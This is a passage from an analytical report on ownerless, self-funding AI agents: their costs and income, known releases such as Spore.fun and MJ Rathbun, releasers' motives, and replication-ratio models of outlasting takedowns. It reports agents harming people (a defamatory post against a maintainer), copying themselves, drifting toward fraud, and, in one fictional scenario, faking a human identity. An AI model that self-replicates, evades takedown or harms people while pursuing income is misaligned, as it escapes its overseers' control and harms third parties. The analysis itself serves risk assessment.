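An agent can fund itself more easily if its costs fall while its income holds steady. Roodman measured a 13-fold yearly fall in the cost of achieving a given benchmark score. The next table applies that rate to Sami's running costs, using both the $30 in the popular account and the more likely $15.

| Running cost per day | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
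| Starting at $30 | $30 | $2.31 | $0.18 |
| Starting at $15 | $15 | $1.15 | $0.09 |

After one year, both agents would still cost more than Sami's income of $0.63 a day. The $15 agent would break even after about 15 months and the $30 agent after about 18. If costs fell only 5-fold a year, the lower of the estimates in *The Price of Progress*, the $15 agent would take about two years to break even and the $30 agent nearly two and a half.

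This calculation assumes that every cost falls at the same rate. If renting a server and moving money always cost $1 a day, an agent earning $0.63 a day would lose money even if its model were free.

Falling costs also weaken the rule that a reserve can only keep an agent running for a limited time. At $15 a day, the first year costs $5,475. If the price then fell 13-fold every year, the second year would cost $421, the third $32, and all the years together less than $6,000. A reserve of $6,000 could then fund the agent forever, but only if it had no fixed costs and could keep switching to newer, cheaper models without breaking itself. Even a fixed cost of $5 a month would eventually empty the account. Still, a modest reserve could last for years if prices kept falling, even with no earnings.

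### Why income may fall too

An agent's income will probably fall when everyone's costs fall. Anyone can download the same model and sell the same service, so sellers will undercut one another until the price is close to the cost of the work. If an agent can do a job that pays $100 for $10, its $90 profit will attract rivals, and the price may soon drop to $15. If better software then cuts the cost to $1, the price can fall again.

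An ownerless agent would be at a disadvantage in such a market. Most of its rivals would have owners who can pass identity checks, talk to a dissatisfied client and restart a crashed program. These rivals can therefore stay profitable at prices where the ownerless agent would lose money. Some clients will also stop hiring anyone and run an agent themselves, paying only for the model.

Data from human freelancers show some of this pressure. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of about 2.26 million Upwork contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. Demand for the kinds of work most exposed to AI fell by about 7% after ChatGPT appeared. Education, work history and ratings became worse predictors of who got hired, while the hourly rate became a better one.

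That helps an agent trying to get its first job, because a seller with no history is at less of a disadvantage, but it limits the agent's income, because a seller who competes on price earns little per job. But OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that projects involving AI have larger budgets and involve more work. Agents that can do such projects could earn more if clients are willing to hire a seller with no accountable owner.

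Better models therefore raise an agent's income only while its rivals don't have them. The older model that fell 13-fold in price can do the same work as before, but that work is probably worth less. To maintain its income, an agent may have to keep buying newer models near the frontier, whose prices may not fall. On the Remote Labor Index, the agent with the best score also needed the largest budget.

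### Whether computing will get more expensive

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* (2026) that the price of computing may rise. Patel reasons that if one high-end data center chip could run a model as good as a human software engineer, then at current salaries people should be willing to rent that chip for more than $250,000 a year, about 15 times the current market rate.

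High rents would normally lead manufacturers to make many more chips, but Patel expects shortages of factories and equipment to hold the growth in AI companies' computing power to about threefold a year, too slow to keep up with the rising value of what chips can do. He says short-term rental prices have risen by more than 40% since February. Chips would then go to the uses that earn the most, which would price out cheap entertainment and an agent that earns $0.63 a day.

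Patel's conclusion depends on AI companies' revenue continuing to grow extraordinarily fast, which he says may well not happen. He also acknowledges that people who predicted lasting scarcity have often been wrong, and he expects computing to become cheap again eventually. History supports that expectation. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* cites an estimate that the cost of computing fell more than a trillion-fold between 1945 and 2006.

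Chips can become more expensive while AI becomes cheaper. Patel is discussing the price of an hour on a chip, and Roodman the price of a given level of ability. If chips became 15 times as expensive in a year when better software cut the computing needed for a task 13-fold, Sami's $15 a day would become about $17. If software improved as much again the next year and chip prices stayed the same, it would fall to $1.33. Patel's forecast would therefore delay break-even by about a year, if the agent's income didn't change.

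Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that a compute shortage will raise the price of the most capable models while smaller, cheaper ones quickly catch up with today's best. That would help an agent that needs only a fixed level of ability, such as one that writes a diary and runs on money its releaser set aside, but hurt one that must compete for work against the newest models.

### Crime as a source of income

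Crime could change these figures by raising an agent's income or removing its costs. Qu and colleagues warn that a revenue-maximizing agent may find that illegal work pays better than legal work, even if its releaser never intended it to break the law. Training a model to respect the law reduces this risk, but they don't expect training to prevent every case. Saul showed a milder form of this behavior in less than a day, when it tried to buy its own customers. An agent can also avoid paying for a model by running it on stolen computing power, as Guan and colleagues designed their experimental worm to do.

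But crime creates victims who complain, and it gives hosts, payment services and the police a reason to look for the agent. Suppose a criminal agent makes a profit of $20 a day and hosts remove it after 10 days on average. It easily meets the break-even condition, but a law-abiding agent that starts with $600 and loses $10 a day lasts longer, because its money takes 60 days to run out.

The criminal agent could outlast the other only by copying itself. If setting up a copy costs $100 and each copy makes an average profit of $200 over its lifetime, it can pay for two more, and the number of copies can grow. If hosts remove each copy after four days, it makes only $80, which isn't enough to replace it.

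## How scarce the motive is: who has released agents, and why

Few agents have covered their costs, but people keep launching them, and some say they want their agents to be free of human control. Their actions and stated reasons are the most direct evidence of how scarce the motive for a rogue release is.

### Three intentions

Someone may intend to launch an autonomous agent, to give up control of it, or to cause serious harm with it. A person who leaves an agent sorting his email overnight wants it to act alone, but expects to take back control in the morning. An artist might release an agent permanently and hope that it never hurts anyone. A thief may intend serious harm but keep control of his agent because it makes him money.

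The claim that motive is the main limit means something different for each intention. It may be true of launching autonomous agents, but that motive is common, since huge numbers of people already run them. For giving up control, the intention that concerns rogue releases, the claim means that many owners could give up control of their agents but almost none want to. For serious harm, it means that people who could cause a catastrophe with an agent rarely want to, which is the subject of Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual" and of Amodei's argument about skill and motive.

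Evidence about one intention is therefore poor evidence about another. We can't tell how many owners would release their agents by counting running agents or criminals.

### Stunts, art and artificial life

The best-known early case is ChaosGPT, from spring 2023. An anonymous user took an agent built on GPT-4, then OpenAI's best closed model, and gave it goals that included destroying humanity and attaining immortality. According to Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, the agent collected material about nuclear weapons and posted tweets meant to influence people, but it couldn't make long-term plans, break into computers, or survive and spread. The theatrical goals and the Twitter account make this look more like a stunt than an attempt at mass murder. The user also didn't put the agent permanently beyond human control, because OpenAI could cut off its access to GPT-4.

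Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the artist Andy Ayrey launched in June 2024 as a performance art experiment, came closer to independence. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) describes how it persuaded the investor Marc Andreessen to give it $50,000 in Bitcoin and inspired a meme coin that speculators briefly valued at $1 billion. That paper says fans launched the coin, but *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) says the agent issued it, which would make the agent look much more capable of acting alone.

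Ayrey responded to this success by looking for more human oversight. He considered setting up a charitable trust to hold the agent's assets, with a board of trustees to guide it. It is also hard to check how much the agent did alone. Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) examined prominent crypto investment agents in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* and found no public wallet addresses that would let them verify Truth Terminal's trades.

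Spore.fun was a more deliberate attempt to let agents fend for themselves. Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, which provides decentralized computing, launched it on 25 December 2024. They wanted to see whether AI agents would evolve if they had to survive in real markets. Phala may also have had a commercial reason, since the agents paid to run on its network. The agents ran in sealed sections of processors that even the machine's owner can't inspect or alter.

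As Hu and Rong describe it, each agent issued a meme coin and used the proceeds to pay for its computing. Once the coin's total value reached $500,000, the agent could produce offspring with slightly altered settings. An agent that didn't reach the threshold by a deadline, for example 14 days, was supposed to destroy itself. The founding rule was that only AI may create AI, and people were meant to influence the agents only by trading the coins, talking to the agents on social media or voting on proposals.

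The original agent had 13 descendants over the next four generations. By 18 May 2025 only the original was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet. One reason was that automated traders bought up new agents' coins the moment they appeared, leaving little for ordinary buyers. The developers rewrote the launch procedure twice to protect later agents. They also had a kill switch, and the social media platform X could suspend the agents' accounts at any time. Hu and Rong, who interviewed two of the core developers, ask whether agents that need this much protection are really evolving in the wild.

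Spore.fun's developers stopped directing their agents day to day but kept the power to rescue or end them. They apparently would have preferred to intervene less. If so, they lacked an agent that could survive without them, and a stronger wish to release their agents would not have given them one.

### Thousands of agents, by the founder's count

Conway Research published Automaton in February 2026, and anyone can download it and launch an agent. COAI Research's *Position* quotes the project's description of a "sovereign AI agent" that runs continuously, improves itself and copies itself. An agent must pay for its computing and stops existing if it can't.

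The founder, Sigil Wen, explained his reasons in an interview summarized in TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026). He believes that models are already intelligent enough to do a great deal, but are held back because a person must sign in, hand over credentials or approve a payment. He also thinks it is safer to develop such agents in public, where people can watch what happens, than in private. He says he aims to remove human approval from agents' day-to-day operation, and he gives no sign of wanting to do harm.

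Wen said that thousands of Automatons were running and upgrading themselves, based on programs contacting the code-sharing site GitHub for the latest version. A closely supervised agent would contact GitHub just as an abandoned one would, so even an accurate figure would not be a count of releases. Wen also said he was buying server credits $1,000 at a time, the agents were using them up within minutes, and he had maxed out his credit cards. A person was therefore paying for at least some of these supposedly self-supporting agents.

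No independent count of Automatons seems to exist, but Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) counted a broader population in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* They examined a public register where anyone can list an AI agent on a blockchain. By 13 May 2026, less than four months after it opened, the register had 173,473 entries on three blockchains. Most were placeholders. Roughly 12,000 had a valid description and at least one declared service (3% of entries on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base). Nearly half of the Ethereum entries came from bulk registrations, the largest of which added 182 agents at once.

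Even those 12,000 are only agents that advertise a service, and most of them presumably have owners. Payment records don't help much either. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied x402, the payment system that Wen considers the missing piece for independent agents. They show that an interested party can generate x402 payments almost for free, and that nothing on the blockchain identifies who controls them. The hundreds of millions of payments that people have cited therefore don't prove that agents have an economy of their own.

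Yu and colleagues had the same difficulty with trading. Of the ten projects they examined, only three actively traded with pooled funds. Four had public wallet addresses, but even then they couldn't tell whether the software had made a transaction or a person had approved it. A wallet doesn't make an agent independent anyway, because an operator can still shut down the model or the servers, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out.

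Some people also have a financial reason to exaggerate an agent's independence. Early buyers of a token linked to an agent profit if later buyers believe that the agent runs itself, so claiming to have given up control can be more lucrative than giving it up. Yu and colleagues found that holders of tokens linked to 11 agents had lost $191.7 million overall, while the top 1% of wallets had gained $1.81 billion.

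### An owner who hardly looked

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun, running on the free framework OpenClaw, submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, rejected it. The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him personally. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the person running the agent came forward anonymously in mid-February.

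Shambaugh published the operator's statement in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator described the agent as a social experiment to find out whether it could contribute to open-source scientific software. The agent had its own accounts and scheduled its own reminders. The operator mostly sent it replies of five to ten words, often telling it to respond to people without asking first. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. After the agent reported negative reactions, the operator told it to act more professionally and left it running. The statement didn't explain why the agent ran for six days after the attack appeared.

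Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while posing as an AI. He based the 75% figure partly on the agent's 59 hours of continuous activity and on how quickly it produced long, researched posts. One reason for doubt was that the operator was anonymous, so nobody could verify the statement. These are one person's estimates, and he was the target of the attack.

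If the most likely explanation is right, the agent did harm even though its operator didn't intend any and never gave up control. Its personality instructions included holding strong opinions and not backing down, but did not include being malicious. The operator could have stopped it at any time. But for days Shambaugh had no idea who was responsible for the agent, so to him it might as well have had no owner. Many more people may be willing to neglect an agent than to formally release one, and victims might notice little difference between the two.

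The table sets these five cases against the three intentions.

| Case | Autonomous launch | Giving up control | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosGPT | Yes | No | Stated goal, probably a stunt |
| Truth Terminal | Yes | No, and its creator considered trustees | No sign of it |
| Spore.fun | Yes | In part, but developers kept a kill switch | No sign of it |
| Automaton | Yes | Possible, but unknown for most users | No sign of it from the founder |
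| MJ Rathbun | Yes | No, but with very little supervision | Probably not |

None of them is a documented case of someone launching an agent and giving up control completely. The Japanese researchers who created Sami, supposedly an abandoned agent, also kept paying for it and repairing it. This pattern fits the view that few people want to give up control, but it also fits the rival positions, because people who do want independent agents may stay involved to keep them from failing.

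### Why anyone would give up control

The best evidence on why people release agents comes from the interviews in *Trustless Autonomy*, a study of decentralized agents. These agents hold the keys to their own wallets and run on blockchains or in sealed hardware, so that in theory no one can tamper with them. Hu and colleagues interviewed 13 people who had deployed such agents, for 60 to 90 minutes each. They found them by emailing known developers and asking for referrals. They also analyzed ten public recordings, mostly from a 2025 conference about AI agents and the cryptocurrency Ethereum. One researcher sorted the material into themes, and others reviewed the work.

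The main motive was trust. People in crypto markets often fear that a token's creator will suddenly sell his holdings and leave everyone else with a worthless coin. One developer explained that people trust these agents because the "private keys are held by agents, not humans, so it won't be dumped". Others distrusted companies that can change or censor an AI system whenever they like. Some thought an agent could carry out a group's decisions more faithfully than an administrator would.

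These answers suggest that an owner can get something in return for giving up control. A creator who can't touch the money may attract more of it, because the promise not to spend it is more believable. An owner can have this motive without malice or idle curiosity, and it could become common if customers reward owners who give up control.

But the creator can reassure investors by giving up only control of the money. He can still switch the agent off, and several participants were glad that somebody could. One said his team remained legally responsible for an agent whose coin someone else had launched, because the team controlled whether the agent kept running. Another wanted human "counselors" who could veto risky actions. A third observed that most current agents collapse when someone cuts off their data feeds or access to outside services.

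Thirteen interviews can show that a motive exists, but not how common it is. At least five of the participants worked for companies that provide decentralized computing, which have a commercial interest in such agents. Anyone planning a harmful release would be unlikely to answer a researcher's email. Hu and colleagues attribute their small sample partly to the technical difficulty of building these agents, which keeps the field small. So a lack of skill was still limiting this kind of release in 2025.

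Qu and colleagues consider the objection that developers have too little incentive to build fully self-sovereign agents, because an agent they can't control may not make them money. They reply that depending less on any single platform makes an agent less exposed to suspensions and rule changes, so it may earn more in the long run.

This reply explains why a developer would want an agent that platforms can't stop, but not why he would want to be unable to stop it himself. Qu and colleagues describe three ways to handle the money when an agent copies itself. Each copy can have its own wallet and keep everything it earns, all the copies can share a wallet with the developer, or each can keep a private wallet and pass part of its surplus to the developer. They expect the two arrangements that pay the developer to appear first, so by their account the profit motive favors agents that keep a link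 to their developer.

Qu and colleagues' other answer is that some developers don't care about profit and may release an agent with its own wallet as an open-ended experiment. They compare this to the early days of Bitcoin, the World Wide Web and the free software project GNU. The comparison only partly fits, because Tim Berners-Lee and Richard Stallman went on guiding the Web and GNU for decades. Bitcoin's anonymous inventor did walk away, but many people chose to keep the system running. These examples show that capable people will build and give away something ambitious without expecting to profit from it, but far fewer have made something that acts by itself and then left it with nobody in charge.

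### Agents that nobody decided to release

An agent can also lose its owner without anyone intending it. Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, imagine agents whose owners die, lose the keys to them, or belong to an online organization whose members stop taking part. An agent on a blockchain would keep running. If it ran out of money it would freeze, but anyone could revive it, even decades later, by adding money to its wallet. Hu and Fangting call such agents "feral".

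This is speculative design, research that invents objects from a possible future to provoke discussion. It is not evidence that feral agents exist. The invented object is a technical standard dated 2035 that requires every blockchain agent to have a human owner and a named heir. Hu and Fangting then describe attacks on their own rule. If the blockchain relies on witnesses to report an owner's death, someone can bribe them to report a false one and take over the agents. An heir might have a reason to kill the owner. In the final attack, an agent hires people to help it fake a human identity and inherits itself under that identity.

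The scenario involves no motive to release anything. Suppose that 10 million people run agents and that each year 1 in 1,000 of them dies or loses interest without switching the agent off. That would leave 10,000 ownerless agents a year. Most would soon stop, because they depend on the owner's computer or bank card. If 1 in 100 could pay its own bills, 100 would remain. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the supply of ownerless agents could come to depend little on motive and mainly on how many agents people run and how long those agents can last unaided.

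### How much the lack of known releases shows

Nobody has documented a complete release, but this sets only a loose upper limit on how many people are willing to make one. If an average of three releases a year became public, there would be only about a 5% chance of a year with none, so a year with none suggests that the average is below three. But if only 1 release in 100 became public, nearly 300 a year could be taking place.

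Such a low rate of discovery is plausible, since short-lived agents leave little trace and an agent can sell illustrations without revealing that its owner has gone. The known cases are also probably a biased sample, because an artist, a startup founder and a research team all benefit from publicity, while someone who fears legal trouble will avoid it. They are therefore better evidence of what motives people have than of how common those motives are.

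Even 300 releases a year would be very few among millions of agent owners, although that is weak evidence about people who can't yet start an agent.

### Whether attempts rise when tools get cheaper

If motive is now the main limit on rogue releases, attempts should no longer rise much as tools get cheaper. There is no yearly count of rogue releases to test this. The closest data cover attacks that people direct with the help of AI.

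CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent versions of existing kinds, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

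Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, so the daily rate rose nearly eightfold, from less than 7 to about 52. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI.

The obvious explanation is that a lack of skill or money had held back people who were already willing to attack. Nothing suggests that malice grew eightfold between spring and autumn, and by Rodrik's rule, a constant level of malice cannot explain the change. For ordinary cyberattacks, these figures are evidence against the idea that motive had been the only important limit.

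A rise in breaches doesn't show that more people became attackers. The number of breaches depends on how many attackers there are, how many attempts each makes, and how often attempts succeed. If better tools let each attacker make four times as many attempts and doubled the success rate, breaches would rise eightfold with no new attackers. One flaw in a popular product could also produce many reports at once. Still, more people may have become willing to attack if news of easy successes attracted imitators.

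The figures are even weaker evidence about ownerless agents, because attackers who want money usually want to keep control. They need to choose targets, negotiate with victims and collect the proceeds, and an agent that acts without them might keep the money or attract the police. Better tools make attacks easier for people who keep control of their agents, so they may increase crime a great deal without leading to more releases. Attackers who only want to cause damage have less reason to keep control, but the British and Japanese figures don't separate them from thieves.

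Crypto agents are closer to the question, and the evidence on them points the other way. Yu and colleagues report that the combined market value of AI agent tokens peaked in January 2025 and fell by 88% to 99% by the middle of the year. AI kept getting cheaper during that time, so cost cannot explain the fall. Agent registrations on Ethereum also declined rapidly in 2026 after more than 13,000 on the first day, although Xiong and colleagues think high transaction fees may have contributed.

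Token prices and registrations suggest that enthusiasm for independent agents depends heavily on fashion and the hope of quick profit, though neither figure counts releases, and most of these agents had owners. Most people drawn in by a craze would probably want to make money from their agents, which is a reason to keep control of them.

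## Whether a harmless release differs sharply from a dangerous one

Most people known to have launched nearly ownerless agents apparently meant no harm. If their agents can still become dangerous, everyone willing to release one adds to the risk. Otherwise, the risk comes from the few people with destructive aims, and the number of well-meaning hobbyists hardly matters.

The best argument for a sharp line is that an agent may last indefinitely if its copies multiply slightly faster than hosts remove them, but is certain to disappear if they multiply slightly more slowly.

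### The replication condition

Qu and colleagues write the condition for a lasting lineage as

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

The left side is the rate at which new working copies come online, and the right side is the rate at which takedowns remove them. Dividing the left side by the right gives the replication ratio, R, the average number of new copies each copy makes before it is removed.

A birth-death process, a standard model of small populations, turns this ratio into odds. In the model, each copy has a constant chance per day of making another copy and a constant chance per day of removal. The next thing to happen to a copy is therefore a new copy with probability R/(R + 1), or removal with probability 1/(R + 1). Let q be the chance that a lineage starting from one copy dies out. That happens if removal comes first, or if copying comes first and the lineages of both copies then die out:

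q = 1/(R + 1) + R/(R + 1) × q²

This equation has two solutions, q = 1 and q = 1/R. If R is 1 or less, extinction is certain. If R is greater than 1, a single copy's lineage dies out with probability 1/R, and the lineages of ten copies all die out with probability (1/R)^10.

| Replication ratio | Average total copies from one launch | Chance that one copy founds a lasting lineage | Chance that ten copies do |
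|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.1 | No limit | 9% | 61% |
| 1.5 | No limit | 33% | 98% |
| 2 | No limit | 50% | 99.9% |

A ratio just below 1 leads to a very different outcome from one just above 1 because small differences compound. Suppose 100 copies are running and each lasts 10 days on average. After a year, the expected number running is about 3 if the ratio is 0.9 and about 3,800 if it is 1.1.

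The two cases are much harder to tell apart early on. At a ratio of 1.1, 91% of single-copy lineages still die out, and the ones that die out produce 11 copies on average. At 0.9, the average is 10. A releaser who watched a few trial lineages fail could easily mistake a dangerous agent for a harmless one.

### Where the model breaks down

The model assumes that rates stay constant, that copies succeed or fail independently, and that there is unlimited room for more. Spore.fun, the experiment in which agents issued coins to fund their offspring, broke all three assumptions within months. Hu and Rong report that the original agent had 2 offspring, and that the next three generations numbered 6, 4 and 1. The average number of offspring per agent therefore rose from 2 to 3, then fell to about 0.7 and then 0.25. Extrapolating from the first two averages would have suggested rapid growth, but only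 the original agent survived.

The agents also shared a weakness, and automated traders wiped out one whole generation by exploiting it in each launch. Shared weaknesses can end even a fast-growing lineage. If there is a 5% chance each month of an event that removes every copy, such as a security fix or a change in a platform's rules, the lineage has less than a 5% chance of lasting five years.

Growth also slows as copies that sell the same service compete for customers and copies that take over other people's machines use up the suitable ones. The ratio then falls toward 1 and the population levels off, so a lineage can last without growing very large.

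Even a single model's copying rate can depend on its instructions. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tested how often agents copied themselves while doing other work. When the instructions included a limit on resources, the rate for OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 90% of runs to 20%, and the Claude models stopped copying themselves altogether. But someone releasing an agent writes its instructions and may leave out any such limit.

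Each ratio therefore depends on the agent and on where and when it runs. There is still a line between harmless and dangerous releases, but an agent can cross it in either direction without changing, because a host becomes stricter or a rival shuts down.

### Copies that work together

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, drop the assumption that copies act independently. They model agents that gain computing power by hacking and use it to run more agents. If the agents work alone, the population grows only when each agent's chance of success exceeds μ/κ, where μ is the share of agents lost during one round of attempts and κ is the number of new agents per existing agent after a success. This threshold doesn't depend on the size of the population, because gains and losses are both proportional to it.

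If the agents cooperate, a larger group can search more possibilities and share what it finds, so its chance of success rises with its size. Crawley and Tanaka write this chance as

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N/N₀)^(−β)

N is the number of agents, p₀ is the success rate in a test with N₀ agents, and β measures how much cooperation helps. The population now shrinks below a critical size and grows above it, which ecologists call a strong Allee effect.

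In Crawley and Tanaka's example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, the population needs a 20% success rate to grow, and β is only 0.035. The critical size is then about 463, so with the same model, a population of 400 would shrink and one of 500 would grow. A better model lowers the critical size. If the 16 agents succeeded 15% of the time, it would be about 90 by the same formula.

These numbers are illustrative, and Crawley and Tanaka do not claim that any existing population is near its threshold. They point out that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published data on cyber tasks cover groups of at most 16 agents. Their model assumes that losses stay constant and that resources do not become scarce. If large groups are easier to detect, the threshold would be higher, or might not exist. Because the model describes only average growth, it doesn't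 give the odds that a small group dies out by chance.

The threshold matters for rogue releases only if the agents cooperate. If 463 hobbyists each launch an agent to do something different, each agent is a population of one. But if released agents find and help one another, a release that would have failed on its own might survive because others are already running, and testing that agent alone would not reveal this.

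### Harm without a threshold

Qu and colleagues describe self-sovereignty as a spectrum of increasing independence rather than a single endpoint. Harm has even less of a threshold, because it depends on what an agent does and how long it has to do it. A lineage on the safe side of the line is certain to die out, but it may still have plenty of time to do harm. If each copy lasts 10 days, a launch gives all copies combined an average of 20 days of running time at a ratio of 0.5, 100 days at 0.9 and 1,000 days at 0.99. The lineage at 0.99 would therefore have 50 times as long to do harm as the one at 0.5.

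An agent can also meet the replication condition without being harmful, so the condition is a poor test of whether a release is dangerous, even though it is a good test of viability.

### Drift

A harmless agent may not stay harmless if crime earns more than honest work. Qu and colleagues assume that an agent's overall goal stays fixed, so an agent can drift in their sense just by continuing to find better ways to pursue an ordinary goal, such as making money.

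Hu and Fangting argue that when an owner disappears, nobody detects or corrects such drift, so it builds up. Their scenario is fiction, but Spore.fun provides a small real example of agents changing after launch. Two of its agents, Adam and Eve, began with identical code. Within about two weeks, Adam was posting that it wanted no human involvement in the design of its offspring, while Eve was welcoming human involvement. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to the agents' stored memories of past conversations, combined with the randomness of the model's output. Hostile users also got an agent to repeat an insult by sending it the same phrase many times, so strangers can cause drift too.

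Adam and Eve changed what they posted, which is a much smaller step than starting to commit fraud, so none of this shows agents drifting into crime.

A population can also drift even if no single agent changes. Suppose that 990 honest agents have a replication ratio of 0.9 and 10 fraudulent ones have a ratio of 1.1, with each copy lasting 10 days on average. After a year, the expected numbers are about 26 honest agents and 385 fraudulent ones. The fraudulent agents have grown from 1% of the population to 94% only because they left more copies.

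This selection favors crime only if crime raises the ratio. Fraud may bring in more money for new copies, but it also attracts takedowns. If the takedowns outweigh the extra money, honest agents will come to dominate. Hosts that remove harmful agents quickly and leave harmless ones alone therefore affect which agents survive as well as how many. Hosts that remove every ownerless agent at the same rate give up that influence over which ones survive.

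### Restarting a dormant agent

The birth-death model treats extinction as permanent, but a program that has stopped can start again. The frozen blockchain agents that Hu and Fangting imagine need only a new deposit to resume, and an agent on an ordinary computer can run again if someone has kept its files.

The person who restarts the agent can connect it to a better model. Suppose the agent had a ratio of 0.9 with an old model and would have 1.1 with a new one. Each restart with the new model then has a 9% chance of starting a lasting lineage. If 20 people try, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 85%. No one could have predicted this from the agent's failures with the old model.

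Restarting a dormant agent with a newer model may add little to the overall risk, though, because the same people could use that model to launch a new agent. The old agent is more useful only if it still has something valuable, such as money, working accounts or regular customers. Someone also has to want to restart it, so its return depends on motive as much as its launch did.

### The worm of 1988

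The clearest historical case of a release that went wrong is the Morris worm. On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a self-copying program on the Internet, which connected about 60,000 computers at the time. According to the Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to show how poor network security was. He meant the worm to spread widely while using so little computing time that nobody would notice it.

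Because several copies on one machine would slow it down and expose the worm, Morris had the worm check whether a machine already held a copy before adding another. But he worried that other programmers would block the worm by making their machines always report that they had a copy, so he had it copy itself anyway one time in seven. He expected people to shut down their machines every week or two, which would clear any extra copies.

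The number of extra copies on a machine depended on how often copies tried to enter it, a rate that Morris guessed and badly underestimated. If one in seven arrivals stays, a machine that copies reach 7 times a week gains one extra copy a week, which routine shutdowns can remove. Under the same rule, a machine that copies reach 700 times in an evening gains 100 extra copies that evening.

Seeley reconstructed the program in *A Tour of the Worm* and found other reasons why its limit on copies failed. When two copies met on a machine, a random draw picked one to shut down, but that copy could keep working for some time first. One copy in seven skipped the check and could never be picked. New copies also had no record of which machines earlier ones had infected, so they kept trying to reinfect them. The main computer science machine at the University of Utah became unusable 77 minutes after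 infection.

Morris tried to undo the release, but he had built no way to recall the worm. He and a friend eventually sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill it, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late.

*Computer Security* (Hoy, Brewer and colleagues, 1989), a US General Accounting Office report, gives the usual figure of up to 6,000 infected computers. That figure reportedly came from applying one university's infection rate to the whole network, and a Harvard researcher thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate. The same researcher estimated the losses at between $100,000 and $10 million, mostly in staff and computing time. The worm was gone from most sites after two days. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) notes that within 12 hours a team at Berkeley had published interim steps to stop its spread. The release did considerable harm but was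 not viable in the sense used here.

Morris's good intentions limited the harm from each copy of the worm, but they didn't prevent the harm from having too many copies. The worm did not delete files or reveal passwords, though computer experts told Hoy and colleagues that with slight changes it could have erased files or secretly altered them for weeks. A malicious author with the same skill could have done far more damage.

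Cornell's inquiry had to guess at Morris's motive because he declined to be interviewed, on his lawyer's advice. Meredith (1989), in *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm*, reports that the panel found "reckless disregard" of the probable consequences and suggested that Morris may have been too absorbed in his creation to have an explicit purpose. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Gives Report on Computer Prank*, the panel saw the worm as neither the creation of a genius nor the act of a criminal. A jury nevertheless convicted him, and he received three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. On appeal, the Second Circuit held that prosecutors had to prove only that he intended to access computers without authorization, not that he intended to cause damage.

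The Morris worm is weaker evidence about agents that rent their own machines. It entered other people's machines without permission from the start, and its copies cost Morris nothing. An agent that rents machines has to pay for each new copy, so a similar mistake would probably empty its account before it clogged a network. Spafford recalls that researchers at Xerox had earlier built worms that moved between machines to do useful work. Self-copying is therefore most dangerous when the copies are free and nobody has agreed to host them.

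### What more launches would add

How sharply releases that fail differ from those that survive affects how much motive matters. If launches succeed or fail independently, the number of people willing to launch agents matters a great deal. If each launch has a 1-in-1,000 chance of lasting, going from 1,000 launches to 3,000 raises the chance that at least one lasts from about 63% to about 95%.

If all launches face the same obstacle, extra launches add nothing until a new model gets past it. The replication ratio shows how abruptly that could change. In the next table, each launch starts with one copy, and lineages succeed or fail independently.

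| Launches | Lasting lineages at a ratio of 0.9 | Expected lasting lineages at 1.1 | Chance of at least one at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.9 | 61% |
| 50 | 0 | 4.5 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 91 | Almost 100% |

At a ratio of 0.9, even a hundredfold increase in launches would not produce one lasting lineage. If a new model then raised the ratio to 1.1, 1,000 launches would produce about 91 on average. Fifty launches would almost certainly produce at least one, so further launches would add lineages but barely change the chance that any existed. If the question is whether *any* release lasts, motive is therefore the main limit only in a middle range, where success is possible but unlikely.

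Success can also depend on both luck and an obstacle that all launches share. Suppose there is a 1-in-10 chance that the current model can get past the obstacle. If it can, each launch has a 1-in-100 chance of lasting. A single launch still has a 1-in-1,000 chance overall, but the chance that at least one agent lasts is only about 10% with 1,000 launches, and about the same with 3,000.

The business trials suggest that shared obstacles matter. Sami and Saul had different budgets and sold different things, but both struggled to find customers and to get past checks designed for humans. Truth Terminal's windfall is evidence against this, since it came from one investor's gift and a craze for one coin. With luck of that kind, each extra launch has its own small chance of success.

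For agents that can do serious harm within hours, tripling the number of launches triples the number of dangerous ones, whether the agents are above or below the replication threshold. Motive therefore has a steadier effect on short-lived harm than on whether agents survive.

### Whether rare agents matter

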